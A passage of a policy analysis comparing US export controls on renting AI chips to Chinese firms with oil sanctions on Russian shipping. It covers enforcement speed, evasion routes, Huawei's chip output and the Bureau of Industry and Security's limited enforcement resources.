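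Wachtmeister and colleagues assumed complete enforcement and a world price of around $100 a barrel. Actual discounts have been uneven. After Washington sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two biggest oil companies, in October 2025, the gap between Russia's main export grade and Brent, the international benchmark, widened from about $12 a barrel to more than $20. An extra $8 on 3.5 million barrels of crude a day costs Russian sellers $28 million a day. Some of that money goes to refiners, and some to the traders and shipowners who handle the oil, who may be Russian. The ships kept sailing, but sellers took longer to find buyers.

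That was close to success for the price cap, which was meant to make Russian oil cheaper without making it scarcer. The November 2026 rule is meant to deny restricted companies the computing itself, and higher costs do little to achieve that. DeepSeek's final V3 run cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. If evasion tripled that price, the run would cost about $17 million. By comparison, Alibaba's capital spending was $7.6 billion in the three months to September (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

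Scarcity also works differently when the target is the buyer. When Russian oil becomes scarce, Russia recovers part of its loss through higher prices, but a Chinese developer that loses access to chips has no similar way to recover. Cutting volume is the only useful measure against a compute customer, although it is the weaker one against an oil exporter.

### Cutting off a cloud customer

| Measure | How fast it works | How easily it can be reversed | What the target keeps |
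|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing a tanker | Hours, after months of preparation | With difficulty | Neither ship nor cargo |
| Designating a tanker | Days to months | By removing it from the list | Ship and cargo |
| Suspending a cloud account | Minutes | At once | Everything already copied out |
| Refusing a licence | Before service begins | On a new application | Nothing from that data centre |
| Listing a company | On publication, after an investigation that may last years | Slowly | Chips already delivered |
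| Ending chip sales and support | Months to years | Quickly | Working chips, as they wear out |
| Penalising a host country | Months | At a political cost | Everything until local firms comply |

A provider can suspend an account faster than a navy can act against a ship, and it can undo a mistaken suspension with an apology and a refund, so it can reasonably suspend on weaker evidence than a seizure needs. But suspension doesn't stop a customer from using a model they have already downloaded. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A customer can download them in an hour and a half over a connection of one gigabit per second.

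Developers save their work every few hours during training in case a machine fails. If a tenant has been copying those files elsewhere and its account disappears four months into a five-month run, it loses only a few hours of progress and can resume wherever it next finds enough chips. The files must also include extra data that the training software keeps, perhaps several times the size of the model, so copying them takes longer than copying the model alone, but still only hours.

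So detecting a violation early matters far more than cutting off access quickly once it is found. Seizing a tanker on the last day of its voyage still deprives the owner of the whole cargo, but a customer whose account is suspended on the last day of training loses almost nothing. Likewise, Anthropic cannot take back the millions of answers that fraudulent accounts collected from Claude.

A lawful tenant can also bring a finished model back to the same chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure already helps Chinese models spread. The November rule depends on who the computing is for. If a Malaysian company downloads an openly released Chinese model and runs it for Malaysian customers, no restricted company is renting the chips.

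**Chips and support.** A data centre that loses its suppliers can keep using its chips until they break. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would be roughly 9% of the chips. Many faults clear with a restart, so an operator with no spare parts would lose fewer than that.

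A company that needs a constant supply of American parts has much less time. In April 2018 BIS banned American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. No tanker designation has worked that fast on a firm that size. The ban was also easy to negotiate away, since President Trump had said publicly that he wanted ZTE back in business.

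Listing a company can be slow for reasons unrelated to the evidence. According to EconoTimes, Commerce listed Megaspeed about two years after opening its inquiry, which it had paused at the Justice Department's request. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, relays reports that the pause followed a call on BIS by Nvidia's general counsel, and that Commerce then held back the listing for months although the Treasury Secretary wanted it. Both accounts could be true. By the time of the listing, Megaspeed's affiliates had already imported billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the listing did not recall any of them.

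### Where the blocked demand would go

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article relaying the South China Morning Post, puts the computing that Chinese firms rent abroad at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October that remote access could make up about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to Chan. If the two estimates cover the same computing, China's total at the end of that year would be equivalent to about 8.4 million H100s. Both estimates were made before the rule.

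Customers could try to stay in the same market by keeping each contract just under the threshold. But dividing 1 million H100s into lots of 757 would take more than 1,300 contracts with unrelated data centres. A single developer can hide a training run that way, but an industry cannot hide its whole supply. A larger gap is in the United States, where the rule does not apply to chips that were never exported. Rhodium Group models a deal in which Washington deliberately sends Chinese customers to the big American cloud companies.

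**Licensed chips in China** are potentially the biggest outlet. If most of the nearly 900,000 chips that Washington had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 were H200s, they would almost match, on paper, the computing that Chinese firms were renting abroad. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted that the licences reportedly allowed each customer up to 75,000 H200s, while nothing capped how many better chips the same customer could rent abroad. But Chan reports that Nvidia says it is "no longer shipping" H200s to China, despite the licences. If shipments resume, they could undo much of the November rule's effect without any evasion.

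Huawei is the main supplier of Chinese-made chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, against 6.89 million for American companies. If a B300 is equivalent to two to four H100s, depending on the kind of work, Huawei's output for the year is equivalent to 124,000 to 640,000 H100s. Even the top of that range is less than Chinese firms were already renting, and Huawei's existing customers will want those chips too.

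The Super Micro smuggling prosecution concerns $2.5 billion of servers. At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is some 60,000 chips, or 6% of the computing that China rented in 2026. Other smuggling surely goes undetected, but smuggling would have to be many times larger than this case to replace the rentals.

In the short term, most of the blocked demand for compute can't easily be met elsewhere. Shadow-fleet owners could find substitutes more easily because many old tankers were available and any of them could carry crude.

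### The case that it will bite

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. James Chai of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore says the rule cuts off a huge part of Chinese firms' access to computing, because they still depend heavily on Nvidia's best chips. Chan quotes both men. Lau's remark is the better evidence, because executives usually prefer to reassure shareholders on earnings calls, and Tencent has rented offshore chips in Japan and Indonesia, so it knows what it is losing. Alibaba said only that the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad.

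Rhodium Group estimates the effect by comparing the computing capacity installed in the United States with the capacity Chinese firms can use at home or abroad. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces the November remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the American lead in 2027 doubles from 6 times China's capacity to 12 times. The scenario combines three measures, so the remote-access rule alone does not explain the doubling.

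### The case that customers will go to rivals

Lau argued the opposite on the same call. He said all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on domestic chips, which were improving very fast. Jensen Huang has argued for years that tighter controls speed up this shift and that the United States is better off keeping China dependent. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies before the rule appeared, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He wants targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment in American innovation.

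The disagreement is really over how fast Chinese factories can grow, and whether American rules change that speed. Rhodium's estimates for 2030 help here:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-making, with rentals through American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If the sceptics are entirely right that strict enforcement turns slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the United States would move from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and its lead would be fivefold in both. On these numbers, the worst outcome of strict enforcement is about the same lead in 2030 as under looser enforcement, after several years of a bigger one. The sceptics' case therefore depends on something the table leaves out. Plausible candidates are lost revenue for American chip companies,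 Chinese retaliation, and a Chinese industry that keeps growing after 2030 and sells its chips to the rest of the world. Nobody knows how fast Huawei's factories would have grown under looser rules, because Beijing has long wanted its own chips and has had little reason to trust American promises.

Rhodium expects Washington to commit fully to neither policy and Beijing to press ahead regardless. In that case, China would have the incentive to replace American chips, and the United States would get only part of the lead.

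### What BIS has to enforce it with

BIS has a small budget and staff for its job. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 financial year and about $235 million for 2026 to run all of American export control, from missile parts to machine tools. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out in 2025 that one export control officer covered the whole of South-East Asia and Australia. BIS carries out somewhat more than 1,000 inspections a year, across all kinds of goods, to check that exports are where they should be. Inspecting a data centre's chips takes longer than inspecting a crate, and checking its tenants requires accountants.

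BIS's civil fines are heavy by comparison and can reach twice the value of the transaction. An operator might rent 1,000 H100s to a restricted company for $17.5 million a year and make a $5 million profit. If BIS values the violation at a year's rent, the fine could be $35 million, and the expected fine would exceed the profit if the chance of being caught were above about one in seven. If BIS instead uses the value of the chips, around $30 million, the fine could be $60 million and the threshold would fall to about one in twelve.

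Those odds are not hopeless, but a foreign operator with no American assets may never pay. The stronger threat is a denial order, like the one that stopped ZTE, which forbids anyone to supply the named company with American technology.

The February 2027 deadline for existing customers will give BIS its first good look at the market, because operators that apply for licences will have to identify their restricted tenants. Those that stay silent will be counting on the bureau's small staff not to catch them. Whether operators take that risk early on will probably depend on what happens to the first one caught, much as American banks' reporting depended on the Bank of Boston's penalty.

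BIS has not said how it will judge success. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing its five high-risk destinations, and does not establish how much of the problem licences would solve beyond what better enforcement of the old rules would. Judging the rule by the number of Entity List additions would repeat the mistake of judging maritime sanctions by the number of tankers designated.

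Oil sanctions have better measures, the number of barrels exported and the discount at which they sell. BIS could use its licence files and operators' records to publish similar figures every quarter, showing how many chips restricted companies are using and how the prices they pay compare with everyone else's. A premium would mean that evasion had become harder, but only a fall in the number of chips, after allowing for rentals BIS cannot see, would mean that the rule was working.
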